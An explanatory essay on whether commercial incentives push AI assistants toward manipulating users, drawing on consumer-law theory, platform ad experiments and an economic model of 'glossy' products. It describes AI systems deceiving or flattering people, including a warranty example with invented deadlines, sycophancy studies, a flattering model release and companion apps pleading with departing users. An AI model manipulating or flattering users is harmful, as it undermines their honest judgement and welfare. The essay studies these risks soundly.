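# Do market incentives push AI towards manipulating its users? The argument and its weak points

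## The argument, its terms and its origins

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Most assistants run on a large language model, a system that has learned how people write by training on a vast amount of text. The companies behind them earn money from subscriptions, advertising, sales commissions or a mix of these. Many writers on AI and on consumer law argue that such companies can earn more by using AI to steer, flatter or hook people than by using it to help them decide and act well. These writers worry about manipulation, which means influencing people by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement, usually without their noticing.

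Most of the reasoning is older than chatbots. Legal scholars worked it out in the 1990s for packaged goods and cigarettes, economists extended it to markets in general, and since about 2020 people who study the risks of AI have applied it to systems that hold conversations. It runs like this:

1. AI makes influence cheap and personal. A company can hold a separate conversation with every user, at very little cost per message, and fit the wording to what that user has already revealed.
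2. Companies profit from some choices that users would reject on reflection, such as a subscription kept out of inertia or a third hour of chat late at night.
3. Users often cannot tell. They never see the answer that a differently designed assistant would have given, and the results of bad advice may arrive months later.
4. Rivals and reputation do not correct this. A competitor cannot easily win customers by curing a harm that the customers have not noticed.
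5. So products drift towards manipulation.

"Drift" here means that a product can become more manipulative without anyone planning it. Companies routinely run A/B tests, which give random groups of users different versions of a product and compare the results. If a slightly more manipulative version scores better, the company keeps it, and the people who ran the test may never learn why it did better.

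### Four ways to answer one question

Persuasion, the broadest term in this debate, covers any attempt, fair or unfair, to change what someone believes or does, so manipulation is one kind of persuasion. A nudge changes how options are presented in a way that alters what people choose, without removing options or changing prices much. An empowering use of AI leaves the person with truer beliefs or better able to act on their own values.

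Suppose someone buying a washing machine asks the shop's AI assistant whether the $90 three-year extended warranty is worth having. If one machine in ten breaks down in that time and a repair costs $200, the average buyer would pay $90 to avoid $20 of repairs.

The assistant might argue openly for the warranty by saying that the shop recommends it, repairs are expensive, and many customers like the peace of mind. This is fair persuasion, since the buyer knows the assistant works for the shop and can discount its advice. Or the shop might use a nudge, where the assistant answers neutrally but the checkout page shows the warranty box already ticked, with one tap to clear it.

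In an example of manipulation, the buyer once mentioned a burst pipe that ruined a floor, and the assistant dwells on water damage even though the warranty does not cover it. The assistant also leaves out the failure rate and adds a false ten-minute deadline. In the empowering answer, the assistant gives the failure rate and the repair price, calculates the expected repair cost, explains what the manufacturer's guarantee already covers, and asks whether a surprise bill of $200 would be hard to meet this year. A buyer on a tight budget might still reasonably take the warranty.

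The boundary of manipulation is unclear. A pre-ticked box works through inertia, which is arguably a weakness of judgement too. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses the best-known case, organ donation. Registrations rise greatly when the form makes people donors unless they opt out. One can call this beneficial manipulation, or object that it overrides people's deliberation even when the outcome is good.

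Carroll and colleagues reviewed earlier definitions of manipulation without settling on a single one. They identified four features that those definitions combine in different ways: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

For Carroll and colleagues, an incentive exists when influencing a person would increase the reward signal, the score a model is trained to raise. To find one, they draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through the person's beliefs or behaviour. A system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They use this definition to separate reliable patterns from accidents, and make no claim about machine minds. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It is one way to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, which they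 define more narrowly as influence that its target generally knows about. Harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and the right comparison is hard to choose. A news recommender, for example, should often change its readers' beliefs.

An argument about markets doesn't need manipulation to be intentional, since markets can drift towards it without anyone planning it. It is harder to drop the requirement that manipulation be covert, because the argument relies heavily on the claim that users cannot tell when they are being manipulated. If a user sees through the burst-pipe reply, that claim no longer holds, and the user can switch to another product.

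*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines the opposite of empowerment. A person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic (not really their own), or their actions go against their values. The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. A conversation with an assistant might leave them believing that the land is degraded scrub when it shelters endangered species. Or they might know the facts, but the conversation might pressure them, without their realising it, into the view that economic needs should override protecting the environment. Or they might know the facts and care about the forest, but be short of time and let the assistant draft a public comment that fails to express their position.

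Disempowerment is a wider category than manipulation, because it can result from an honest error, such as a badly drafted comment. But it doesn't include every change AI makes to what people do. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars and gains GPS has lost a skill but, under this definition, has not lost any power. The definition also depends on the user's values, which an outsider can seldom see from a chat log, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rate conversations for their potential to disempower.

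### Possible, actual and profitable

The second step of the argument is easy to grant, because almost every seller profits from some purchases that customers regret. But helping people also earns money, through renewals, recommendations and users who come to trust an assistant with bigger tasks. The conclusion therefore follows only if manipulation earns more than help does.

The incentive gradient is the change in a company's profit when its product becomes slightly more manipulative or slightly more empowering. To take invented figures, a small increase in manipulation might bring in $2 a year per user in extra commissions but cost $3 in cancelled subscriptions. The gradient would then point towards helping users, even though the manipulation got them to buy things. If the cancellations cost only $1, it would point towards manipulation. The gradient can also change with the amount of manipulation,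 so that a little flattery raises profit but a lot of it drives users away.

Carroll and colleagues use "incentive" for a feature of a model's training, whereas the gradient is a feature of a company's finances. The two match only as far as the reward signal tracks profit, since a company can train a model to seek approval in ways that lose the company money.

Writers on the subject often conflate three claims: that manipulation is possible, that it happens, and that it is more profitable than helping. A supermarket example shows the difference. *Taking Behavioralism Seriously* (Hanson and Kysar, 1999) cites a magazine article reporting that the maker of Campbell's soup knew that shelving its cans out of alphabetical order would raise sales by six per cent, as shoppers looking for one soup came across others. A laboratory experiment in which volunteers picked up the wrong can would show that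 the trick is possible. A survey that found jumbled shelves across the country would show that it happens. The six per cent figure comes closer to showing that it is more profitable, but it covers only soup sales. It leaves out shoppers who lost patience and went to another shop, and whatever a tidy shelf with better soup might have sold.

Evidence about AI can be divided in the same way. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, called it plausible that such models are, or could become, powerful tools for persuasion, which supports the claim about what is possible. Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, provides evidence about what happens in ordinary use. Neither work was designed to measure what a company earned from the behaviour.

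One claim also doesn't imply the next. Manipulation can happen without being profitable, because models learn from human writing, which, as Carroll and colleagues point out, contains manipulation. It can also be profitable and still not happen, since, as they stress, a system may have an incentive to manipulate but lack the data, training or capacity to act on it.

### From soup cans to chatbots

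Hanson and Kysar were writing for scholars of products liability, the law on injuries from unsafe goods. Psychologists, above all Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, had documented many systematic errors in human judgement. Legal scholars were arguing over whether these errors lead consumers, on balance, to overestimate or underestimate the dangers of products. Hanson and Kysar thought the question was unanswerable, because the errors have opposing effects and nobody could predict which would dominate in a given shop. They also thought it was irrelevant, because a seller can pick out the errors that raise sales and trigger those.

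They compared the seller to an experimental psychologist. Survey subjects will probably show a framing effect, a change in their answers that comes from wording alone, because the researcher who writes the survey is hoping for one. A seller likewise controls the conditions in which customers choose, and has a stronger financial motive to influence them.

Their most influential step concerned competition. The economist Milton Friedman had defended the assumption of rational behaviour by arguing that people in markets act "as if" they were calculating their best interest, whether or not they are. Hanson and Kysar turned this reasoning around, arguing that the firms that survive will act as if they had studied the psychology of error, even if nobody there has. They named the result "market manipulation" and proposed it as a new kind of market failure, alongside familiar ones such as unequal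 information. They concluded that manipulation is inevitable, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supported. They themselves described the soup story and others like it as anecdotal. In a companion article on supermarkets, petrol stations and above all cigarettes, they set out to show only that at least some manipulation occurs.

The Nobel laureate economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller took the idea beyond the law reviews in *Phishing for Phools* (2015), applying it to personal finance, health, the stability of the economy and the quality of government. They use "phishing" to mean getting people to do things that serve the phisherman and not the target. They describe a general mechanism in which someone will, sooner or later, exploit any human weakness that offers an unusual profit. In an interview with the International Monetary Fund (2015), Akerlof added that people think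 largely in stories and that the phisherman tries to graft a convenient story onto the target, a description that fits conversation better than supermarket displays.

A year before the book, Calo asked in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014) why Hanson and Kysar's theory had so little effect on regulation, though other academics cited it widely. He suggested that the stakes had been too small. A consumer paid a little extra or bought something on impulse, and the firm gained only a little. Calo summed up market manipulation as "nudging for profit" and argued that digital commerce would raise the stakes, because an online firm records everything the customer does, designs every detail of the screen, and can choose when to make an offer.

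A firm can also look for each customer's weak points. Calo proposed that, instead of guessing at a bias and then testing for it as a psychologist does, a firm could work backwards from millions of transactions. It would model how customers normally behave, flag the departures that made money, note the circumstances (the hour, the place, the colour of the page) and wait for them to recur. It would not need to know why the pattern occurred. In Calo's invented example, people pay more for silver jewellery after a power cut. The firm could also use A/B tests to try things out on thousands of people at once. Much of this was still a forecast in 2014, and the examples Calo documented were milder. One was a redesigned progress bar that made a wait feel eleven per cent shorter. He also granted that the same technology can help consumers, for instance by letting them scan a barcode and compare prices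 on the spot.

*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) considers software that learns from what people say, while Calo's firm learns from what customers click. The post, which Kokotajlo labelled speculation, also appears on the site of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. It lists six kinds of tool, including analysers that test and target messages, feeds that select a person's news, "coaches" that advise a human persuader, and chatbots that companies continually tune to hold users' attention and could later retrain to change their opinions. Kokotajlo argued that many persuasion strategies work only after a great deal of refinement. No human has the time or data for that, but an AI system can draw on millions of conversations with similar people. Such tools would also get feedback quickly, whereas past propagandists had to wait for slow and noisy signs of success. His main concern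 was the spread of ideologies, and he mentioned advertising only in passing. He expected progress to be gradual, with defences improving as well.

Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, applied the argument to how AI models are trained. She described persuasion as a profitable use of AI and easy to train for. A company that wants a persuasive model can run A/B tests, or pay people to chat with it and then ask what they believe. By her arithmetic, $100 million at $20 an hour buys 30 million ten-minute conversations. Training a model to explain things correctly costs more, because experts have to check each explanation. So a company that trains on simple customer feedback may end up with a persuasive product even if it has no wish to persuade anyone, because the model will tend to tell people what they want to hear.

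Barnes also gave reasons for doubt. Evolution should have made people hard for strangers to manipulate. Attempts at political persuasion in the United States have had small effects, if any. What people say right after a conversation is poor evidence of what they will believe or do later. On profit, she cited the roughly $400 billion spent on digital advertising in 2020. That shows a large demand for persuasion, but not whether persuasion would earn more than a more helpful product.

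Critics have three standard objections to this line of thought, based on competition, reputation and user choice. Arnold Kling, who reviewed *Phishing for Phools* for Econlib, replied that in many markets competition, together with cultural norms and regulation, lets mostly decent firms survive. A commentary on Mises Wire, a free-market site, cited the economist Oliver Williamson's work on how people in markets protect themselves through contracts and the reputations of those they deal with. Kling also complained that Akerlof and Shiller offer no objective way to tell manipulating people from giving them what they want.

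## What would show that manipulation pays

Measurement can, in principle, answer Kling's complaint. A company would A/B test versions of its product and measure separately which earns most and which leaves people worse off in their own judgment.

Evidence that manipulation pays would have to show that it raises profit. Clicks, messages and even revenue can rise while profit falls, because refunds, support staff and computing time all cost money. Steering people towards a product may not earn more from them either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an experiment on shopping with AI chat, the way the assistant promoted sponsored products affected how often people picked them. Total sales did not differ significantly between the conditions, although the researchers had predicted that conversation would raise them. Such steering is profitable only if sponsors pay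 the shop more than it would have earned on the products that the sponsored ones displaced.

The measurement also has to cover the whole time a customer stays, since a feature can bring in money this month by using up goodwill that would have kept the customer for another year. It has to compare the manipulative version of the product with both a plain version and one where the same effort went into empowering users, because beating the plain version shows only that manipulation earns more than doing nothing.

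Profit alone cannot identify manipulation, because a real improvement to a product raises profit too. Researchers can also ask users what the product is worth to them. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) did this with 53,083 users in a long-running Facebook experiment in which a random group saw no ads in their feeds. Users were asked what they would accept to go without Facebook, through offers that gave them a reason to answer honestly. The value they placed on Facebook did not differ significantly between the groups with and without ads.

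That method suits ads, which people can see, but works badly for covert influence, because someone who hasn't noticed the manipulation may value the product as much as before. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* used a better design for that case. Participants chose between keeping a product and taking cash, then learned which products had been sponsored and could change their minds. If someone switches to the cash at that point, that is evidence that they consider their first choice a mistake.

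### A worked example

Suppose a company earns a margin (income minus running costs) of $1.00 a month from each user of its assistant, and 4 per cent of the remaining users leave every month (the churn). Then 96 per cent of the original users remain in the second month, about 92 per cent in the third, and so on. The average user therefore yields a total margin of 1 + 0.96 + 0.96² + … dollars, which adds up to $1.00 divided by 0.04, or $25. In general, if churn is constant, a user is worth the monthly margin divided by the monthly churn.

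The company then tries a manipulative feature that raises the margin to $1.10, and a helpful one that leaves the margin unchanged but leads more people to stay. All the figures are invented.

| Version | Monthly margin | Monthly churn | Value of a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $1.00 | 4.0% | $25.00 |
| Manipulative, many users leave | $1.10 | 5.0% | $22.00 |
| Manipulative, few users leave | $1.10 | 4.2% | $26.19 |
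| Helpful | $1.00 | 3.5% | $28.57 |

A one-month test of revenue would show a 10 per cent gain for the manipulative feature in both cases, and no gain for the helpful one. Over a user's whole stay, the manipulative feature earns less than the plain product if churn rises to 5 per cent, and more if it rises to 4.2 per cent. The break-even point is 4.4 per cent, because a 10 per cent rise in margin offsets a 10 per cent rise in churn. But even at 4.2 per cent, the manipulative version earns less than the helpful one. It would match the helpful version only if its churn fell to 3.85 per cent, which is below the plain product's rate.

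Running the test for longer may not reveal the loss. At 5 per cent churn, the manipulative version's monthly profit drops behind the plain version's in month 11, but its total profit since the start stays ahead until month 24. An analyst who added up a full year of profit would find the manipulative version about 4 per cent ahead and wrongly recommend it. The analyst has to estimate churn instead and project it forward. With about 40,000 users in each group, a one-month test would probably detect a rise in churn from 4 to 4.4 per cent. That is a small number of users for a large company, but the test works only if the extra users start leaving at once.

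The formula also leaves out new customers, who may avoid a product with a bad reputation, and it treats a dollar in three years as equal to a dollar today. A company that discounts future income by 1 per cent a month could tolerate churn of up to 4.5 per cent, so discounting makes manipulation slightly more likely to pay.

### Tickets, search ads and radio ads

Companies ran some large experiments of roughly this kind in the 2010s, before AI assistants were widely used. StubHub, a site for reselling event tickets, ran the one closest to manipulation. Since January 2014 it had shown every ticket at its full price, including a buyer's fee of about 15 per cent. Between 19 and 31 August 2015 it hid the fee from a random half of its US visitors until they reached the checkout.

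Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020), in *Price Salience and Product Choice*, analysed the results for several million users. Visitors who saw the fee only at the checkout spent almost 21 per cent more than those who saw it from the start. They were 14 per cent more likely to buy something, and those who bought tended to choose more expensive seats, nearer the stage. Click records show that they were also 19 per cent more likely to pick out a ticket. Once they reached the checkout and saw the fee, they were 45 per cent less likely than the other group to complete the purchase, but so many more of them got that far that sales still rose. Even people with ten or more earlier visits to the site spent 15 per cent more when the fee came late.

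Showing fees late did not seem to drive buyers away. Over the next 12 months, buyers who had seen the fee late were 3.3 per cent less likely to abandon StubHub than buyers who had seen it upfront. Blake and colleagues urge caution about this figure, because people who buy also learn how fast and reliable the site is. In addition, StubHub began showing fees late across the whole site on 1 September, so both groups had the same treatment for nearly all of those 12 months. The comparison therefore measures how less than two weeks of extra exposure affected loyalty, and provides very little evidence about the effect of a year's exposure.

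The experiment measured revenue, which is probably a fair guide to profit here, since StubHub sells other people's tickets and an extra sale costs it little. It did not directly measure whether buyers were worse off. But the half of visitors who saw the full price from the start bought less and chose cheaper seats, which suggests that the late fee led others to spend more than they would have if they had seen the full price upfront. Some of those buyers did get a better view for the extra money.

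Google experimented with the number and quality of ads on its search pages. Showing more ads isn't manipulation in itself, but users have to put up with them, so these experiments show how people respond when a company tries to earn more from each visit at their expense. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, wanted to measure how users learn to ignore ads, which is called "ads blindness".

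People who see more ads will click differently both because there is more to click on and because their habits have changed. Hohnhold and colleagues separated these effects by giving one of two groups altered ads, typically for about three months, and then showing both groups identical pages. Any difference that remained had to come from what people had learned. They also tracked this learning as it happened by showing the altered ads to a fresh random set of users each day and comparing them with the people who had been seeing those ads all along.

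People learned to click on ads less after seeing poor ones and more after seeing good ones. Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click, and cut the number of ads on mobile search by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users and the business, though their summary gives no monetary figures. The accompanying conference paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), suggests that websites in general could carry fewer ads with a "neutral, or even positive" effect on business in the long run. Google staff wrote both accounts.

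Pandora, an internet radio service, ran the longest of the three experiments, from June 2014 to April 2016. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Pandora divided part of its audience into nine groups. Each group got three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with one ad per break, two ads per break, or breaks that alternated between one and two. Listeners stayed in the same group for 21 months. Including a large control group, the study covered almost 35 million people. Because Pandora could not always find an advertiser for a slot, the number of ads listeners actually heard ranged from 2.7 to 5 an hour.

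Each extra ad per hour cut listening by 2.1 per cent by the final month. Most of the fall came from people opening the app on fewer days or giving it up, and less than a fifth came from people listening for less time on the days they used it. The effect kept growing for 12 to 15 months and ended up three times as large as a test of a month or two would have found.

Some annoyed listeners paid to avoid the ads. Each extra ad per hour raised the share of people with an ad-free subscription, at $4.99 a month, by 0.14 percentage points, and the share who had stopped listening altogether by 0.34 points. Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) found in a later Pandora trial, with over seven million users and 18 months of data, that the effect on subscriptions settled within six months, while the effect on listening took more than a year. A company that stopped such a test at six months would have counted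 nearly all of the new subscribers but missed part of the lost listening.

The published figures don't establish that the extra ads lost Pandora money. One more ad per hour increased the usual load by 28 per cent, while listening fell by 2 per cent. If Pandora had sold the extra slots at its usual price, its advertising income would have risen by about a quarter, even after 21 months. But Pandora might well have struggled to do so, because about three in ten of its existing slots were already going unfilled. Goli and colleagues thought that more ads for everyone might cost Pandora too much, but their agreement with the company ruled out a full cost-benefit analysis.

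Hiding fees raised StubHub's revenue with no visible penalty, cutting ads helped Google, and the effect on Pandora's profit is unknown. These differences make sense given how people use each service. Most StubHub visitors during the experiment were new to the site. They buy tickets rarely, so they have few chances to learn about the fee, and StubHub has little repeat business to lose. People search constantly, and they learn from bad ads to ignore ads, which are what Google sells. Pandora's listeners hear every ad and can leave, but most put up with the ads, and some of the others subscribe to the paid version.

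This kind of tolerance seems common. In a field experiment with 1,810 Facebook users, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) found that hiding 82 per cent of ads increased users' time on the site by only 6 per cent.

None of these results applies directly to AI assistants. People may consult an assistant as often as a search engine, which gives the company a lot of future business to protect. But a slanted recommendation is much harder to notice than an advertisement in the middle of a song.

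### Tests on AI assistants

There appears to be no published experiment that tests whether manipulation by an AI assistant is profitable in the long run, though companies may have run some privately. The published tests cover shorter periods or compare something else.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes the experiment nearest in scale. From May to September 2026, 100 commercial websites randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to no assistant, a general-purpose AI model, or Javo, a sales assistant trained on millions of commercial conversations. Twenty of the sites also offered human sales staff. Compared with no assistant, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10 per cent after refunds and cancellations, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points either way. Returns and complaints did not rise.

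The study tested ordinary selling rather than manipulation, since the rules for both AI assistants banned false deadlines, false scarcity and invented reviews. If anything, it suggests that good salesmanship pays. Javo asked about the customer's needs before recommending anything in 82 per cent of conversations, against 61 per cent for the general-purpose model. But the study included no manipulative version for comparison, so it cannot show whether breaking the rules would have paid better.

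There are also reasons to treat the numbers carefully. Tannenbaum founded the company that sells Javo and does not claim that the statistics were independently reviewed. Sites earned 10 per cent more revenue per visitor with Javo than with no assistant, and 17 per cent more than with the general-purpose model. This implies that they earned roughly 6 per cent less with the general-purpose model than with no assistant, an odd result that someone outside the company ought to check.

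Other trials are shorter still. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), a set of experiments at an online retailer, includes a two-month trial with 44,000 customers, a random group of whom got a chatbot that answered their questions before they bought. Most of the retailer's other experiments were also short. In *AdsWorldEngine*, Zuo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a new system for placing ads in Copilot, Microsoft's consumer assistant. In 20 days it raised advertising revenue per thousand, the trade's usual unit, by 22 per cent, and ads appeared far more widely. The researchers report no effect on whether users came back.

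The Copilot system is trained to take users' annoyance into account. The part that decides whether to show an ad loses one point for missing a good opportunity and two for showing an ad where human reviewers thought it unwelcome. These weights reflect a judgement about how much an intrusive ad costs the company, and a 20-day test can't show whether two points is too many or too few.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, according to *chatgpt ads hit 100m in six weeks*, an article on the advertising trade site PPC Land. On 26 March, OpenAI (2026) reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", without giving the figures or explaining how it measured trust. The result may well be accurate, but six weeks may be too short for the full effect to appear. In Pandora's experiment, phasing in the different ad loads took about six weeks, and the response kept growing for about another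 year.

### From weak evidence to strong

The kinds of evidence in this debate differ in how much they can establish. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A capability demonstration, such as a laboratory study in which a model changes volunteers' choices | AI can influence people in this way | Whether any product does so |
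| An audit of products in use, such as a count of companion apps that plead with users who say goodbye | The behaviour happens, and how often | Whether the company gains from it |
| A short A/B test, such as the one OpenAI ran before releasing a flattering model in April 2025 | The immediate effect on ratings, use or revenue | Who leaves later, and what that costs |
| A long-run profit experiment | The effect on profit over a customer's stay | How rivals, suppliers and potential customers would react if the whole company changed |
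| A change of business model, with data from before and after | The effect on the whole company, including those reactions | Whether something else changed at the same time |

Even the last two kinds need separate evidence about users, and their order is debatable. A long experiment compares random groups, which makes it much easier to tell what caused a difference between them. But the company's public reputation and prices are the same for every group, so the experiment misses effects that depend on the company as a whole.

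A before-and-after comparison at StubHub found effects that an experiment on buyers was not designed to detect. After the entire site began showing fees late in the purchase, sellers started to list more front-row seats and set round-number prices. But Blake and colleagues could not tell whether the change had pushed ticket prices up or down, because the tickets on sale in September were for different events from those in August, and the American football season had just begun. A before-and-after comparison should therefore rank first only when there is a similar company that didn't change, or an earlier experiment that points the same way.

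## How slow learning by users makes manipulation profitable

No published trial settles whether a manipulative assistant would be profitable in the long run, but economists have worked out conditions under which it would be. The best-known attempt is a mathematical model by Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (2025). Whether manipulation is profitable depends mainly on how long users mistake a bad product for a good one. They first circulated the paper as *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023) and revised it in a 2024 manuscript.

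### What the platform sells and what the user knows

A platform has several products and at each moment offers a user one of them at a price. A good product is worth 1 to the user for as long as they use it, and a bad one is worth 0. At first, neither the platform nor the user knows which products are good, and the user can't feel the difference directly. The user learns only from bad news, such as a breakdown or an unexpected bill, which proves that a product is bad. Bad products eventually produce such news unless they are glossy.

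Glossiness is whatever makes a product look better than it is until the user finds out. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of mobile games such as Candy Crush and FarmVille, which attract players with polished graphics and easy early wins and then earn money from in-game purchases. While a bad product stays glossy, users get no bad news about it. The gloss wears off at a random moment, and from then on bad news can arrive as it does for any other bad product.

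| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | The number of products |
| μ | The user's estimate of the chance that a product is good |
| λ | The chance that a bad product is glossy |
| ρ | The rate at which gloss wears off, so that it lasts 1/ρ on average |
| γ | The rate at which a bad product without gloss produces bad news |
| r | The rate at which both sides discount the future |

If a product's gloss wears off at a rate of 0.1 a month and bad news then arrives at a rate of 0.5 a month, someone who keeps using the product gets the bad news after 12 months on average: 10 for the gloss to wear off and 2 more for the news to arrive.

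Until then, the user's confidence grows, because each month without bad news makes it more likely that the product is good. The user reasons correctly, and μ rises at the rate μ(1 − μ)(1 − λ)γ. The rate includes the factor (1 − λ) because users know that glossy products exist. The more likely it is that gloss explains the lack of bad news, the less they infer from it.

The platform sets the price, and the user can only accept or refuse it. Since the platform can work out μ, the probability the user assigns to the product being good, it charges exactly that much, so a user who is 60 per cent sure pays 0.60. The platform chooses its offers to maximise the expected value of ∫ r e^(−rt) μ dt, the discounted stream of those prices. Its income therefore depends on how good the user thinks the product is, and actual quality matters to it only because bad news would end the sale.

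In the version without AI, the platform knows no more than the user. It offers the product that the user rates highest until bad news about it arrives, then moves on to the next. With AI, the platform can study the purchases, page visits and reviews of similar people to tell which products start out glossy for this user. The user's only mistake is to judge each offer as if the platform still knew no more than they do, so they never ask why it chose this product.

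### Why the speed of discovery decides who gains

In an invented example, a user gives each of two products an even chance of being good, and half of all bad products are glossy. The platform can see that product A is glossy, which in this model means it is certainly bad. Product B is not glossy, which raises its chance of being good from one in two to two in three. The user knows none of this and will pay the same price for either.

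If gloss fades almost at once, A will soon produce bad news and stop selling, while B has a two-in-three chance of selling indefinitely, so the platform offers B. The user pays 0.50 for something worth 0.67 on average, and both the user and the platform gain from AI. Without AI, the price would have equaled the expected value, and the user would only have broken even on average. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the helpfulness effect.

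If gloss never fades, the platform prefers A. It knows that A is worthless, but A will never produce bad news, whereas B has a one-in-three chance of doing so. It would choose A even if the user rated it slightly below B. As time passes without bad news, the user becomes more confident and the price climbs from 0.50 towards 0.67. Through this manipulation effect, the platform's profit rises and the user gets nothing for their money. Their combined welfare also falls, since the platform's income is only a transfer from the user, who might otherwise have had a good product. Slow discovery makes manipulation more harmful as well as more profitable, because the user stays with the bad product for longer.

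The third result is that a larger range of products can make things worse for users, again provided that gloss lasts. With the same figures, any given product has a one-in-four chance of being both bad and glossy. A platform with two products has a 44 per cent chance of having at least one like this, and a platform with ten has a 94 per cent chance. A wider range also helps users by giving them more alternatives when a product fails, but that benefit shrinks quickly as products are added. The harm outweighs this benefit only if users start with similar opinions of all the products and the platform already has enough of them. If half of all bad products are glossy, two products are enough. The result could matter a great deal for AI assistants, because an assistant that writes each reply from scratch has, in effect, an enormous range of products.

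These theorems show that users lose if gloss fades slowly enough and gain if it fades fast enough, but they don't quantify either speed and establish little about the range between. Acemoglu and colleagues did not test the model on data. In the 2023 version, they call for empirical work to find out how common this kind of manipulation is.

### A simpler break-even calculation

A cruder example, which does not come from Acemoglu and colleagues, shows how slow discovery must be for manipulation to pay off financially. A sound product earns a company $2 a period for ten periods, or $20 in total. A glossy one earns $3 a period until the user finds out and leaves, so it earns $6 if discovery takes two periods and $24 if it takes eight. The two products earn the same if discovery takes 6⅔ periods, so the glossy one earns more if it lasts at least seven full periods.

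Users learn at different speeds, and the company's incentive depends on its average earnings per user. If half of them find out after four periods and the other half stay for all ten, the glossy product earns $12 from each user in the first group and $30 from each in the second. The average is $21, so it pays to sell the product even though half the customers find out well before the break-even point.

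The example also depends on users leaving the company altogether. Suppose that a user who finds out after two periods switches to the company's sound product for the remaining eight. The company then earns $6 + $16 = $22, which is more than it would have earned by selling the sound product from the start, so manipulation pays even though the user finds out quickly. Quick discovery makes manipulation unprofitable only if it costs the company more than sales of the manipulative product.

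Users may keep buying even after they learn the truth. StubHub showed buyers its fee late, but still before they paid, and many bought anyway. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a user who learns the truth will no longer pay anything for the product. That is reasonable for a worthless product, but less so for a useful one with an irritating fee, or for an app that people use out of habit but wish they didn't.

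Subscriptions probably weaken the motive to manipulate users, but don't remove it. When an assistant's price is the same every month, its maker can't charge more as the user's confidence grows. The maker gains from making answers look better than they are only if the user stays longer or buys something else.

### Which kinds of AI advice people can check

If it matters this much how quickly users notice manipulation, then manipulation should be more worrying in some tasks than in others. The order below is a judgement based on how each task works, because researchers do not seem to have measured how long people take to notice bad advice from an assistant.

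| What the assistant helps with | When bad help usually comes to light | What can delay discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Within minutes, when the program fails | The program runs but has a security hole |
| Choosing a restaurant | The same evening | The diner never tries the better place next door |
| Choosing a loan | After months or years | The borrower doesn't compare the rate with other offers |
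| A quarrel with a partner | After months, if ever | Nobody can see how a different response would have gone |
| A political question | Possibly never | Little in the user's own life would settle it |

People can judge quality quickly when feedback is immediate. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) reports an experiment with three music recommenders of differing accuracy. Participants' trust matched each system's accuracy within the first ten trials and stayed about the same afterwards. But the recommendations changed how much participants liked the songs, particularly when they trusted the system. A trusted adviser can therefore affect the evidence people use to judge it, even in matters of taste, where the user seems to be the final authority.

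How quickly users notice a flaw depends on the kind of flaw as much as the kind of task. A user will notice that code crashes, but won't notice that it leaks customers' data until somebody exploits the leak. A diner finds out that the food was bad, but not that the restaurant paid for the recommendation and that a better restaurant was nearby. A company that wanted to profit from bad advice would therefore do best with answers that are slightly worse than the user could have had, but good enough that the user doesn't complain.

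Some evidence suggests that AI models flatter people more when answers are hard to check. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, cite two comparisons. Çelebi and colleagues (2026) found that models were more likely to accept wrong answers from users who claimed expertise in international law than in elementary mathematics. Ranaldi and Pucci (2025) found more sycophancy on matters of opinion than on questions with an objective answer. Both findings fit the speed-of-discovery condition, but there are simpler explanations. Models may be less accurate in law than in arithmetic, and their answers on matters of opinion may not be firm to begin with. Neither finding shows whether the flattery made money.

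Trust can also spread from easy tasks to hard ones. Someone who has watched an assistant fix their code fifty times may trust its advice on a mortgage. Acemoglu and colleagues leave this out, since users in their model learn nothing about one product from using another. If trust does carry over, a company could manipulate users only where they can't check, and its good record elsewhere would delay discovery. But one exposed trick could also damage trust in everything else the assistant does, which would make manipulation riskier.

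If users are slow to discover that advice was bad, a company has the opportunity to manipulate them, but someone also has to profit from the bad advice. It is easy to imagine who would profit when the advice is about a loan, and harder when it is about a quarrel between partners, unless the quarrel keeps the user chatting.

### If users suspect manipulation

Acemoglu and colleagues report that their main results still hold if the platform makes some errors in spotting gloss, also has information about true quality, or can observe when the gloss wears off. The results depend much more on their assumption that users suspect nothing.

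A fully rational user would wonder why the platform was offering this product and not the one they rated highest. Acemoglu and colleagues describe one possible equilibrium in which such a user treats every unexpected offer as manipulation, so the platform can make no use of its data. This protects the user from glossy products, but helpful recommendations are often unexpected too, so the user also loses the benefit that AI brings when gloss fades quickly.

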